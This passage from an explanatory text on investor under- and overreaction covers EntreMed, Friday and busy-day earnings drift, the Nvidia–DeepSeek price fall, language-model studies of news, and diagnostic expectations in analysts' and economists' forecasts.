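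Averages also hide large differences between people. In a laboratory experiment, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024, *Belief Bias Identification*) found evidence of every bias he tested for, including optimism, pessimism and a tendency to see streaks in random sequences, and the mix varied widely from person to person. In the card experiment, some people overreacted to signals that most people underreacted to. Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public who had never done the task. Errors in the card experiment shrank with only a few rounds of practice, so professional forecasters may make smaller ones, at least where they get quick and clear feedback.

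## News that investors overlook, and old news that moves prices

On Sunday 3 May 1998, the New York Times reported on its front page that two new drugs had eliminated tumours in mice. EntreMed, a small biotechnology company in Maryland, held the rights to develop them. Its shares had closed at $12.06 on Friday. On Monday they opened at $85 and closed near $52. CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998) estimated that the rise added $509 million to the company's market value. Strickland reported in the trade publication BioWorld that traders bought and sold 23.5 million shares that day, although the company had issued only 12.3 million.

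Nature had published the finding more than five months earlier, in November 1997, and several newspapers, including the Times, had covered it then. The shares had risen by about a quarter and then slipped back. They closed above $30 for three weeks after the front-page story. In November 1998 the Wall Street Journal reported that other laboratories had failed to reproduce the results, and the price fell to about $25, still twice its level before the front-page story.

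The economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev, who documented the case in 2001, concluded that the May article contained no genuinely new information. If they are right, investors made a mistake at least once, whatever the shares were worth. Either the discovery justified $30 and the price was far too low for five months, or it justified $12 and investors overreacted in May. The article did quote the biologist James Watson predicting a cure for cancer within two years, a remark he later disputed, and that prediction could count as new information. But even at $30 a share, investors would have been paying about $220 million for it.

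### What happens when some investors miss the news

Investors can't read everything, so some learn of news late. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, modeled a market with attentive investors, who use news at once, and distracted investors, who don't see it until later.

Suppose a share is worth £100 and good news makes it worth £110. At any price P, attentive investors want to buy in proportion to 110 − P, and distracted investors want to sell in proportion to P − 100. If 60% of investors are attentive, purchases match sales when 0.6 × (110 − P) = 0.4 × (P − 100), which gives a price of £106. When the distracted investors notice the news, the price rises to £110. In general, if a fraction d of investors are distracted and the news changes the share's value by w, the price moves by (1 − d) × w at first and by d × w later.

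Attentive investors could make £4 a share by buying at £106, but they don't buy enough to close the gap because other news might lower the price before they sell. Distracted investors, like Hong and Stein's newswatchers, learn nothing from the price rise.

If 60% of investors are distracted instead of 40%, the first price move shrinks from £6 to £4 and the later drift grows from £4 to £6, so the total stays at £10. Less informative news would shrink both the first move and the drift.

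The fraction of the price move that comes late is a minimum estimate of the fraction of investors who were distracted. Distracted investors know less about the company, so they see the stock as riskier and trade less. If they trade half as much for the same expected gain, the first price is £107.50, and only a quarter of the move comes late although 40% of investors missed the news.

### Fridays and busy days

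DellaVigna and Pollet guessed that investors pay less attention just before a weekend. They studied 143,583 American earnings announcements from 1995 to mid-2006, of which 8,166 came on Fridays. They began in 1995 because the databases often recorded earlier announcements a day or more late, which could make a Thursday announcement look like a Friday one. They measured each earnings surprise against analysts' forecasts.

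In *Driven to Distraction* (2007), Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh instead measured distraction by the number of other companies reporting on the same day. On a typical day between 1995 and 2004, 71 companies reported, but on one day in ten at least 290 did. They sorted announcements into ten groups by this number and compared the busiest group with the quietest.

The table gives the return on the companies with the best surprises minus the return on those with the worst, before any statistical controls. The Friday study measures the drift up to 75 trading days after the announcement, and the busy-day study measures it up to 61.

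| Day of announcement | First two days | Later drift | Part of the total that came late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 6.6% | 5.1% | 42% |
| Friday | 5.7% | 9.8% | 62% |
| Quiet day | 7.1% | 2.8% | 28% |
| Busy day | 5.7% | 7.4% | 57% |

Across several ways of grouping earnings surprises, DellaVigna and Pollet estimate that the initial stock price reaction is about 15% smaller for Friday announcements than for those on other days, and the later drift about 70% larger. Trading volume around Friday announcements was also 8% lower. The extra drift mostly appeared 30 or more trading days after the report, too late to be explained by investors catching up on Monday morning. Investors may have noticed the old report only when something else made them look at the company again.

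After controlling for company size, the number of analysts and calendar effects, Hirshleifer and colleagues still found that the first reaction was about 20% weaker on the busiest days than on the quietest. Reports from other industries distracted investors more than reports from the same industry. In the version published two years later, they also found that large earnings surprises at other companies were more distracting than small ones.

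Two features of the results don't fit the simple model. In both studies, the total response is larger on the supposedly distracting days, whereas distraction should change only its timing. Fridays are also the quietest weekday, averaging 69 announcements against 152 on Thursdays, so if competing reports distract investors, Friday reports should get more attention than most.

### Were the Friday companies different?

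Companies choose when to report. Suppose earnings news moves one kind of company's shares by 4% and another kind's by 6%, whatever the day, and only the first kind ever reports on a Friday. The average reaction will be 4% on Fridays and between 4% and 6% on other days, even if investors are equally attentive all week.

In *Are Friday announcements special?*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) tested for this by separating companies that had announced something on a Friday at least once from companies that never had. They looked at earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share buybacks and new share issues. For all five, the Friday companies also got weaker reactions from Monday to Thursday. The difference between Fridays and other days disappeared when they looked only at the Friday companies, according to Vedrashko's (2016) summary of the research. According to the abstract for Michaely's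 seminar at the Tinbergen Institute, the earnings result also disappears when each company is compared with itself.

DellaVigna and Pollet controlled for company size and for how variable a company's surprises were, but they acknowledged that nobody can fully control for differences between companies. The later comparison is more convincing because it doesn't require researchers to know what those differences are.

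Friday evenings may still be unusual. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news* (2016), the same three researchers found that companies release their worst earnings news then, and that the largest price drift follows these announcements. They attribute this to managers' opportunism, since insiders also trade in the direction of the news afterwards. In *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?* (2021), Chapple, Duong and Truong found no sign of Friday inattention in Australia, where companies must disclose important news as it arises. They say the American effect survives for earnings announcements, which contradicts Michaely and his co-authors' account of their own results.

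The evidence for the busy-day result is stronger, but the same objection could apply. Larger companies tend to report on busy days, and if the companies that report then are a kind whose shares always respond slowly, they would show a weak first reaction and a strong drift on any day. Hirshleifer and colleagues could control only for characteristics they could measure.

### News about another company

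Investors can also miss news that affects a company because the news is about another company. American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so anyone can look up which suppliers depend on which customers. Lauren Cohen and Andrea Frazzini used these disclosures in a 2008 paper to test whether suppliers' share prices respond promptly to news about their customers.

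One of their examples was Coastcast, which made golf club heads and sold about half of its output to Callaway. In June 2001 Callaway warned that its profits would be much lower than expected, and its shares fell by about 30% in two days. Coastcast's shares barely moved at first, and fell only over the following two months.

To test this more widely, Cohen and Frazzini ranked suppliers each month by their customers' share returns the month before, using data from 1980 to 2004. Buying the suppliers of the best performers and selling those of the worst earned more than 1.5% a month after adjusting for risk. The delay was shorter when the same mutual funds owned shares in both the customer and the supplier. That supports the attention explanation, because managers who follow both companies are the most likely to notice the connection.

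### Buying whatever is in the news

In the two-group model, more attention always brings the price closer to its proper value. But publicity can attract people who buy a share without learning anything about its value. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean argued in 2008 that this happens because buying and selling require different searches. Private investors who want to sell mostly choose from the few shares they own. When buying, they have thousands to choose from and tend to consider the ones that have caught their eye.

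Barber and Odean tested this with brokers' trading records, including those of about 78,000 American households from 1991 to 1996. They counted a share as attention-grabbing if it was in the news, was trading in unusually large volume or had made an extreme price move the day before. Private investors bought more of these shares than they sold, after large falls as well as large rises. Professional fund managers did not show this pattern.

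This buying pushes the price up whether the news is good or bad. Suppose it adds £3 to a £100 share. News worth +£10 then takes the price to £113, an overreaction, and news worth −£10 takes it to £93, an underreaction. Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest this could explain why competing reports weakened the reaction to good news more than to bad news. On a busy day fewer private investors notice a company's good results, so fewer of them add to the rise.

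EntreMed fits this account of attention-driven buying well. The story was easy to understand, it concerned a widely feared disease, and shares in one small company were the obvious thing to buy. An analyst who had valued the shares at $22 told Strickland that the price had probably risen too high. Shares in other biotechnology companies rose too, though the article contained nothing new about them.

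Old news rarely has such an effect. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News*, analysed 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 American shares from 2023 to 2026 and found that 55% were further coverage of an existing story. They also matched 17,510 rumours with the next non-rumour report of the same kind about the same company. Prices moved 0.36% in the rumour's direction on the day it appeared and 0.01% on the day of the later report.

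### Nvidia and DeepSeek

In January 2025 a much larger company's shares fell on news that was a week old. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a language model called R1 on 20 January. R1 performed about as well as leading American models on many reasoning tests, and anyone could download it. In late December the company had published a related model, V3, and said the computing for V3's final training run had cost about $5.6 million, far less than people believed its American rivals were spending.

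Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies use to train and run their models, so a cheap way to build good models might reduce its sales. Yet its shares rose from $137.71 on the last trading day before R1's release to $142.62 on Friday 24 January. Over that weekend DeepSeek's app climbed to the top of Apple's American download chart and the story spread well beyond the technology press. On Monday Nvidia closed at $118.42, down 17%. It lost about $590 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then.

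On one reading, this resembles EntreMed, because the model and the claim about its cost were already public but the shares did not fall until wide publicity drew everyone's attention at once. Investors had underreacted for a week if the news really was bad for Nvidia, and overreacted on Monday if it wasn't.

Another explanation is that investors could learn little about Nvidia from the release until somebody had worked out what it implied. Outsiders needed time to try R1 and to judge whether the cost figure was credible and what it left out, such as earlier research and failed experiments. They also had to work out how cheaper AI would affect demand for chips. Each model might need fewer chips, but lower prices might increase the use of AI so much that total demand would rise. The app's popularity was also new information about how strong a competitor DeepSeek was. Investors had only four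 trading days to consider R1 before the fall, compared with more than five months to consider EntreMed's drugs.

Later prices don't show whether the fall was a mistake, because other news about AI spending arrived throughout the recovery. Nvidia rose 9% on Tuesday, was below Monday's close again by 3 February, and was back near $139 by the middle of that month. The suddenness of the fall suggests that attention played some part, since investors working out the implications separately would probably have sold over several days. But analysts who spent the same weekend on the same question could also have reached their conclusions at the same time. The case for a mistake is therefore weaker than it was for EntreMed.

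### Numbers, stories and language models

EntreMed and Nvidia are single cases, chosen because the price moves were extraordinary. Kargarzadeh and colleagues ran a more systematic test. They used a language model to sort articles into 17 types of event, then looked at which types led to drift and which to reversal. They measured returns over days 6 to 20 after publication and counted a move in the direction of the news as positive.

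Comparing returns with the market's was misleading, because many shares in their data lagged the market whether or not there was news about them. Small companies with neutral news lagged by 0.92% over the following month. Gains after good news therefore seemed to reverse and losses after bad news seemed to continue, by about 0.6% each. When they subtracted the average return after neutral news about companies of similar size, both effects fell to almost zero.

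The remaining effect varied by type of news. Prices drifted by a further 0.22% after earnings reports and 0.35% after news about dividends and buybacks. They reversed by 0.18% after product launches and by 0.34% after articles linking a company to the wider economy. Kargarzadeh and colleagues conclude that markets "underreact to numbers and overreact to stories". The earnings, dividend and economy results remain statistically significant after correcting for testing 17 types of news at once, but the launch result is borderline. The researchers chose the types partly by looking at how prices had behaved in a pilot study, so the classification is less independent of the results than it should be.

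*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, November 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, tested whether language models could spot such errors in time to profit from them. The models read news about S&P 500 companies with the names removed and estimated how far each share price should move. The researchers fixed their methods before unsealing the test data, which covered January to July 2026.

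For each piece of news, they compared the price change with a model's estimate of the change the news justified. A slope of 1 would mean that prices had moved by the full estimated amount, and a slope of 0 that they had not moved towards the estimate at all. With one commercial model's estimates, the slope twenty trading days after the news was 0.78 for numerical news and −0.04 for narrative news.

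This is compatible with the August result. Prices can move the right way after a profit figure, drift a little further and stay there, while a move after a launch fades. But a slope near zero could also mean that the model was bad at valuing stories, in which case the slope would not be evidence about investors. The comparison was descriptive, and the researchers' planned test found no significant difference in continuation over the next week between numerical and narrative news.

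The models failed to identify when the market had made a mistake. After each day's close, they assessed whether the reaction had been too small or too large. In the 5,021 cases that the commercial model classified as underreactions, the price had moved against the apparent direction of the news, and the model predicted that it would finish 0.38 of a typical daily move in the direction of the news. Twenty trading days later, it was still 1.04 typical daily moves in the opposite direction. None of the planned trading strategies made a reliable profit after costs. The opening price already reflected the news that the commercial models read before the market opened, and their estimates were almost unrelated to share price moves during the rest of the day.

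The test covered only seven months and only large companies, whose shares many professionals watch, so errors may be easier to find elsewhere. Both papers are preprints. Several of their authors work for companies that sell AI or trading tools and had reason to hope for a profitable strategy, which makes their failure to find one more credible. That failure also suggests why underreaction is hard to recognize from the news alone. A share may fall on apparently good results because investors had expected better ones, and an article about the results may not mention what they expected.

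## Analysts' long-term growth forecasts and diagnostic expectations

Share analysts, unlike most investors, put some of their expectations on record. Besides next quarter's profit, many forecast how fast a company's earnings per share will grow each year over its next business cycle, a period of three to five years. A single earnings report is weak evidence about growth that far ahead, so the signal-strength rule from the laboratory suggests that analysts will overreact when they revise these long-term forecasts. In 1996 the economist Rafael La Porta found that shares in companies with the highest growth forecasts later earned much less than shares in companies with the lowest.

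### Favoured and unfavoured companies

In *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo et al., 2019), La Porta and three co-authors repeated the test with 20 more years of data. They sorted American companies into ten groups each December from 1981 to 2015 by analysts' average forecast of long-term growth. Analysts expected earnings per share to grow by 4% a year in the bottom group and 38% in the top group. Over the following year, shares returned 15% on average in the bottom group and 3% in the top group.

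The top group contained many young companies, and 31% of its companies were losing money. Among companies that had been profitable three years before the sort, average earnings per share had since grown from $1 to $1.56 in the top group and fallen from $1 to $0.92 in the bottom group. Analysts raised their forecasts for the top group during those three years and cut them during the next three, most sharply in the first year after the sort. Their forecasts for the bottom group fell and then recovered, but these changes were smaller.

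Analysts were right that the top group would grow faster. Its earnings per share grew by an average of 11% a year over the five years after the sort, against 8% for all other companies, but analysts had forecast 39%. Over five years, $1 of earnings grows to $5.19 at 39% a year and to $1.69 at 11%. The growth figures leave out companies that were making losses at the start or the end of the five years.

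Investors seem to have shared the analysts' optimism. In the days around earnings announcements, shares in the top group tended to beat the market in the years before the sort and lag it afterwards. If investors had not been too optimistic as well, the later reports would not have disappointed them.

### From representativeness to a forecasting formula

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1972 that people often judge how common something is by how representative it is. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in some comparison group, even if few members of the group have it. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) gives the example of red hair among the Irish. Only about 10% of Irish people have it, but that is ten times the worldwide share, so red-haired Irish people come to mind easily and people overestimate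 how many there are.

In the model, the judged share of each trait is proportional to

true share × (true share / share in the comparison group)^θ

The parameter θ (theta) measures how strongly representativeness distorts judgment, and at θ = 0 people judge correctly. The table uses the formula with θ = 0.5.

| Hair colour | Irish people | World | Judged share of Irish people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 10% | 1% | 23% |
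| Blond or light brown | 40% | 14% | 49% |
| Dark brown | 50% | 85% | 28% |

For red hair, the formula gives 10% × √10, or 31.6%. The three results add up to 137.6%, and dividing by that total brings red hair to 23%.

Forecasters face a similar task when news arrives. The group is now the range of possible futures given the news, and the comparison group is the range of futures as it looked before. People with diagnostic expectations overweight the outcomes that recent news has made more likely than before. If the possible outcomes follow a bell curve and the news moves the curve without changing its width, the distortion moves the curve further in the same direction. The forecast is then

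diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast − previous rational forecast)

Suppose analysts rightly expected a company to grow by 10% a year, and good results justify raising that to 16%. With θ = 0.5, they exaggerate the revision of 6 percentage points by half and forecast 19%. If the next period brings no news, the rational forecast stays at 16% and there is no new revision to exaggerate. The analysts' forecast therefore drops back to 16%, although nothing bad has happened.

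Bordalo and his co-authors say that these forecasts contain a "kernel of truth" because they move in the right direction, but too far. The error is larger when the news is more informative about the future. If the news has no bearing on the future, the rational forecast doesn't change and the formula predicts no error.

Even a moderate error in a forecast can badly distort the judged chance of extreme outcomes. Suppose good news makes a forecaster too optimistic by one standard deviation. The true chance of an outcome more than two standard deviations below average is 2.3%, but the forecaster puts it at 0.1%. An outcome equally far above average is just as likely, but the forecaster puts its chance at 16%.

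### Fitting the formula to analysts

In the growth-forecast study, Bordalo and colleagues assume that analysts cannot observe a company's underlying strength and must infer it from erratic earnings. In their model, strong growth slightly raises the very small chance that a company is the next Google, and analysts exaggerate the increase. The data partly support this, because the group with the highest growth forecasts contained more exceptional performers than the others, though far fewer than the forecasts implied.

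Bordalo and colleagues also estimated error-on-revision slopes. The slope was −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, for the change in the forecast over one year and the error over the next three. It was −0.31 for the change over three years and the error over the next five. If analysts had raised a company's forecast by ten percentage points over three years, its growth typically fell short of the forecast by about three points a year more than if they had left the forecast unchanged. Because averaging analysts' forecasts tends to raise the slope, a negative slope is strong evidence of overreaction. The researchers did find some underreaction in forecasts of earnings only one or two years ahead.

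To estimate θ, they simulated earnings and forecasts and looked for the settings that best reproduced two of the slopes and how long changes in actual earnings last. The best fit was θ = 0.90, so analysts reacted nearly twice as strongly to news as they should have. In that fit, analysts also compared the present with about three years earlier, further back than in the simple formula.

This procedure used no share prices, so the model could easily have failed to match returns. The simulated shares returned 14.0% in the bottom group and 5.4% in the top group, and this gap of 8.6 points is reasonably close to the real gap of 12. The model matched analysts' forecasts less well. Its simulated analysts expected the top group to grow by 22.5% a year, far below the 39% that real analysts expected. It also predicts that analysts will be too pessimistic about the bottom group, but real analysts were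 too optimistic about that group as well.

The earlier credit study produced almost the same estimate of θ, 0.91, from professional forecasts of how much more interest companies with middling credit ratings pay than the American government. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the credit study had only 64 quarters of data and Bordalo and colleagues described its calculation as "back of the envelope". The two estimates also make different assumptions about memory, so they don't measure quite the same thing. Random mistakes in forecasts could make θ look larger than it is. Averaging across analysts reduces this problem in the growth study, but it doesn't remove mistakes that analysts share.

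### Incentives, risk and extrapolation

Analysts may have reasons to publish flattering forecasts, which is the usual explanation for their optimism about nearly all companies. This could explain some of the gap between 22.5% and 39%. It cannot easily explain the returns, because flattering forecasts hurt investors only if investors believe them. Analysts might also raise their forecasts for companies that investors are already excited about. In that case the forecasts still reflect what investors believe, even if analysts privately disagree.

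Risk is a weak explanation for the low returns on the favoured companies. Their shares were more sensitive to the market than those of the bottom group and did worse when it fell, so investors should have demanded a higher return for holding them. The gap in returns remained statistically significant after adjustment for Fama and French's three factors, but not when Bordalo and colleagues also adjusted for the high returns on profitable companies or on low-beta shares. Whether that undermines their explanation depends on why those shares earn more, the same problem that arises with cheap shares and long-run reversal. Forecast errors are harder to attribute to risk, because a change in the return investors require can move share prices but doesn't explain why earnings would fall short of forecasts year after year.

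Investors and analysts might instead project the past forward. Companies in the top group had high past returns as well as high past growth, so their later returns overlap with the three-year reversal that De Bondt and Thaler found. The gap between the top and bottom groups was about the same among recent winners as among recent losers, so momentum does not explain it. Chasing rising prices alone would also not easily explain why the disappointment showed up when companies reported their earnings.

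Analysts cut their forecasts for the top group by an average of 2.6 percentage points between one annual report and the next, and they cut them even for companies that had beaten expectations. This counts against a mechanical rule for projecting earnings, under which analysts raise a forecast when earnings beat expectations and cut it when they fall short. It also suggests that analysts know fast growth usually slows. A rational analyst would make similar cuts, so the evidence that analysts overreacted comes from their forecast errors, not from these cuts.

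In 2024 the same four economists published *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, which applies the argument to the whole market. They combined analysts' long-term growth forecasts for S&P 500 companies into an index. When the index was high, earnings growth later tended to disappoint and the market tended to earn low returns. This evidence is thinner than the evidence from hundreds of individual companies a year. Four decades contain only eight separate five-year periods, so one episode, such as the technology boom of the late 1990s, can strongly influence the result.

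### When shocks fade quickly

Under diagnostic expectations, people should make no error when news has no bearing on the future. *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an experiment. In the main version, 207 people recruited online watched a series in which each number equalled a fixed fraction of the one before plus a random shock. This fraction, the persistence of the series, varied across participants from 0, where a shock disappears by the next round, to 1, where it is permanent. Participants saw 40 numbers, then forecast the next two in each of 40 rounds, and earned more for accurate forecasts.

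The researchers estimated the persistence that the forecasts implied. Someone who forecasts 12 after seeing 20, for example, is acting as if the persistence were 0.6. The table compares these estimates with the predictions of two rules. The diagnostic column uses θ = 0.5 in the formula, which for a series like this implies a persistence of ρ × [1 + θ × (1 − ρ²)], where ρ is the true persistence. The last column uses the weights that Bastianello and Imas estimated in their own experiment, 0.4 on the true persistence and 0.6 on a default of 0.9.

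| True persistence | Implied by participants' forecasts | Diagnostic formula | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.94 |

People overreacted most when shocks faded fastest. At a persistence of 0, the best forecast is always 0, but participants forecast about 9 after seeing a value of 20. The diagnostic formula does well for persistent series but fails when persistence is 0. A larger θ would not help, because θ multiplies the change in the best forecast, which is 0 here. The default rule comes within 0.09 of the participants in every row, although its weights come from a different task.

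Another explanation, from Afrouzi and colleagues, is that using past information takes effort, so people rely too much on the latest number when judging the long-run average. After a high number, participants think the average is high and raise all their forecasts. The researchers tested this by drawing a red line at zero on the screen, or by making participants click on the number from ten rounds earlier. Both changes reduced overreaction. Telling students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology what kind of process generated the numbers made no difference.

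Longer-horizon forecasts help to separate two explanations of overreaction, misjudging persistence and misjudging the average. Someone who mistakes a persistence of 0.4 for 0.77 will expect only about 7% of today's number to remain after ten rounds, so the mistake hardly affects a distant forecast, whereas misjudging the average causes a lasting error. Overreaction was stronger at longer horizons, a result that Afrouzi and colleagues also report in the version published in 2023.

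Other researchers still favour misjudged persistence. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025), in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*, compared it with diagnostic expectations and with overconfidence in private signals, and found that it best explained their participants' forecasts. The participants forecast only the current value and the next one, so the experiment could not show whether the errors fade at longer horizons. Wang (2019), in *Under- and Overreaction in Yield Curve Expectations*, suggests that forecasters misjudge persistence because they have limited capacity to track many series, so their estimate of one series' persistence is biased towards the average for related ones. That would produce overreaction where shocks fade faster than average and underreaction where they last longer.

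Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) revise the diagnostic model so that people overreact more to weaker signals and at longer horizons. The revised model better fits the evidence from card experiments and the difference between analysts' short-term and long-term forecasts.

Evidence from the stock market doesn't settle how persistence affects overreaction. Bordalo and colleagues predicted more overreaction when earnings changes last longer, because good news is then more informative about the future. Consistent with this, the return gap between their bottom and top groups was 11.5 points among companies in industries with the most persistent earnings and 7.2 points among those in industries with the least persistent. Afrouzi and colleagues compared returns on shares that are cheap and shares that are expensive relative to companies' accounting value, and found a larger gap for companies whose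 sales growth was less persistent. If both gaps measure overreaction, the two results conflict.

### News with extreme outcomes

If analysts overestimate the number of firms that will become the next Google, investors will probably overreact most to the kinds of news that occasionally lead to extreme outcomes. Spencer Kwon and Johnny Tang tested this across types of corporate announcement. They reported that investors overreacted to the types that sometimes lead to extreme outcomes and underreacted to routine ones.

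The formula for representativeness can produce stronger overreaction to one piece of news than to another that justifies the same price rise. Suppose a product launch raises the chance that a £100 share will double in value from 1% to 4%. The price should rise by £3. With θ = 0.5, investors put the new chance at 7.8%, and the price rises by £6.80. Suppose instead that a routine earnings report raises the chance of a good year, worth an extra £6 a share, from 25% to 75%. The price should again rise by £3, but investors put the new chance at 90%, and the price rises by £3.90. Investors can exaggerate a probability of 4% by a much larger proportion than one of 75%.

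Diagnostic expectations alone therefore predict overreaction to both announcements. Underreaction to the routine earnings report requires another mechanism, such as inattention. If only 70% of each rise happens immediately, the price still rises £4.76 too much after the launch but £2.73 too little after the earnings report.

Kargarzadeh and colleagues' study of news articles fits this account. They found drift after earnings and dividend news and a smaller, borderline reversal after product launches. But they sorted the news by whether it consisted of numbers or stories, and a product launch is a story that also has an uncertain outcome, so either feature could explain the reversal. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to study stories with predictable consequences, or numerical announcements that occasionally transform a company, such as drug trial results.

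## Economic forecasters: the consensus underreacts while individuals overreact

Economists at banks, universities and research firms forecast inflation, growth and interest rates several times a year, and surveys have recorded their forecasts since the late 1960s. The average of these forecasts more often moves too little than too far in response to news, although many individual economists move their own forecasts too far. Share analysts' forecasts of companies' long-term growth, by contrast, moved too far even when researchers averaged them.

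### Revisions that predict the next revision

Suppose economists expect growth of 2.0% next year, then cut the forecast to 1.8% in spring and to 1.6% in summer. If each forecast had used everything they knew at the time, the spring cut would not have helped predict the summer one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast weakly efficient if its errors and later revisions are uncorrelated with its earlier revisions. This is the martingale property again, and testing for correlated revisions requires only the record of past forecasts. He tested forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of his 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so a cut tended to be followed by another cut.

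Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, found that forecasters absorbed news slowly. They thought the pattern fitted people who dislike making large, rapid changes. Such an economist might privately expect growth of 1.4% but publish 1.8% in spring and lower the figure in steps. The published forecast would underreact even though the economist's opinion did not.

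Dovern, Fritsche and colleagues (2014), in *Information Rigidities*, applied Nordhaus's test to growth forecasts for 36 countries, using 188,639 forecasts by individual institutions. They regressed the change in the consensus over three months on its change over the previous three. For forecasts made near the end of the target year, the coefficient was 0.37 in advanced economies and 0.41 in emerging ones, so a cut of one point was followed, on average, by a further cut of about 0.4 points. Revisions to individual forecasts were much less predictable, which suggests that averaging produces some of the consensus's sluggishness.

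### The slope for American inflation

Coibion and Gorodnichenko used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, in which about 40 economists give anonymous forecasts each quarter for the current quarter and the next four. According to a 2020 study of economists' forecasts by Bordalo and colleagues, Coibion and Gorodnichenko's 2015 article found an error-on-revision slope of about 1.2 for the consensus forecast of inflation over the coming year. Across 13 economic variables, the average slope was close to 0.7, and for eight of them it was significantly positive.

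A slope of 1.2 is large. When the consensus inflation forecast rises by 0.5 percentage points, inflation turns out on average 0.6 points above the new forecast. The forecast should have risen by 1.1 points, so the actual revision was only about 45% of the right size.

### How an average can lag when nobody makes a mistake

In the noisy-information model, every economist has a private and imperfect view of the economy. One talks to retailers, another studies wage settlements. Suppose they all start from the same forecast and inflation will turn out d points higher. Each economist sees d plus some private noise, e, which differs from person to person and averages zero. A careful economist raises her forecast by only a fraction G of what she sees, because some of it is noise:

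revision = G × (d + e)

error = d − revision = (1 − G) × d − G × e

Real news, d, pushes the revision and the error in the same direction, because she moves her forecast the right way but not far enough. Noise, e, pushes them in opposite directions, because it moves her forecast away from the truth. The best value of G is the variance of d divided by the sum of the variances of d and e. At that value the two effects cancel, so her revisions do not predict her errors.

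Averaging removes the noise, because one economist's e offsets another's. The consensus revision is G × d and the consensus error is (1 − G) × d. Dividing the second by the first gives the consensus slope:

b = (1 − G) / G

If economists give new information a weight G of 0.45, the slope is 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, which is about what Coibion and Gorodnichenko found. When inflation is heading one point higher, the consensus rises by 0.45 points, so inflation turns out 0.55 points above it. If the economists use the same weight next quarter, the consensus will close 45% of the remaining gap, rising by another 0.25 points, and then by 0.14. Each revision is 0.55 times the one before, which is the kind of correlation between successive revisions that Nordhaus detected. The two tests measure the same thing, so the coefficient of about 0.4 that Dovern and colleagues found for growth corresponds to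 a slope of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.7.

The consensus underreacts in this model because no economist sees all the private information. If they could pool what they know, the noise would cancel and their forecast would adjust fully to the news.

Mankiw and Reis's 2002 sticky-information model leads to the same formula from a different assumption. Gathering information takes effort, so each quarter a fraction λ of economists keep their old forecasts while the rest update theirs using all available information. The consensus moves by (1 − λ) × d and misses by λ × d, so the slope is λ/(1 − λ). A slope of 1.22 implies that 55% of economists keep their old forecasts in any quarter and that the average economist updates about every seven months.

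Survey data contradict this literal version. Bordalo and colleagues found that in an average quarter, only about 5% of those forecasting the GDP price index (a measure of inflation that covers everything the country produces) left their forecasts unchanged. Even for the interest rate that the Federal Reserve controls, the share was 23%. Dovern and colleagues also found that forecasters updated often, and concluded that noisy information fits the data better.

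Frydman and Stillwagon (2021) emphasize that Coibion and Gorodnichenko's two models predict a positive slope only for average forecasts. Both models predict a slope of zero for each individual economist, so individual forecasts provide a direct test of whether people reason correctly.

### The regression person by person

Bordalo and colleagues ran that test on 22 series of forecasts, up to 2016. Some came from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and others from Blue Chip, a survey of about 40 major financial institutions that publishes the forecasters' names. They estimated the slope for the consensus and then a common slope for all the individual forecasts. The table gives some of the results from the Survey of Professional Forecasters.

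| Forecast, about a year ahead | Consensus slope | Individual slope |
|---|---|---|
| GDP before adjusting for inflation | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Consumer prices | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| GDP price index | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |

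The consensus slope was positive in 17 of the 22 series. The individual slope was negative in 14, eight of them significant at the 5% level. When an individual economist raised a GDP forecast by one point, the outcome typically fell 0.22 points short of the new forecast, but when the consensus forecast rose by one point, the outcome typically exceeded it by 0.56 points.

Economists who are always too optimistic can make the pooled slope misleadingly high. Suppose one habitually forecasts growth a point too high. As the facts come in, she keeps lowering her forecasts, but they remain above the outcome. Her revisions and her errors are both negative, which looks like underreaction to news but is caused by her initial optimism. Bordalo and colleagues therefore also allowed each economist to have a different average error. The slope was then negative in 16 series, significantly so in 12.

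They also estimated a separate slope for each economist. For most variables, 20% to 30% of economists had significantly negative slopes and about 5% had significantly positive ones. Half of the panelists took part for 16 quarters or fewer, so many of these estimates are unreliable.

The results are weakest for the GDP price index, the series with the most famous consensus slope. Its individual slope of 0.18 is not statistically different from zero, and the median economist's slope was −0.11. The original noisy-information model, which assumes rational forecasters, is adequate for that series. Individual economists underreacted when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates, which neither that model nor a theory of overreaction explains.

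For the other series, Bordalo and colleagues combine noisy private information with diagnostic expectations, the model fitted earlier to stock analysts' growth forecasts. Their estimates of θ, which measures the size of the distortion, average about 0.5, so the typical forecaster reacts to news 1.5 times as strongly as she should.

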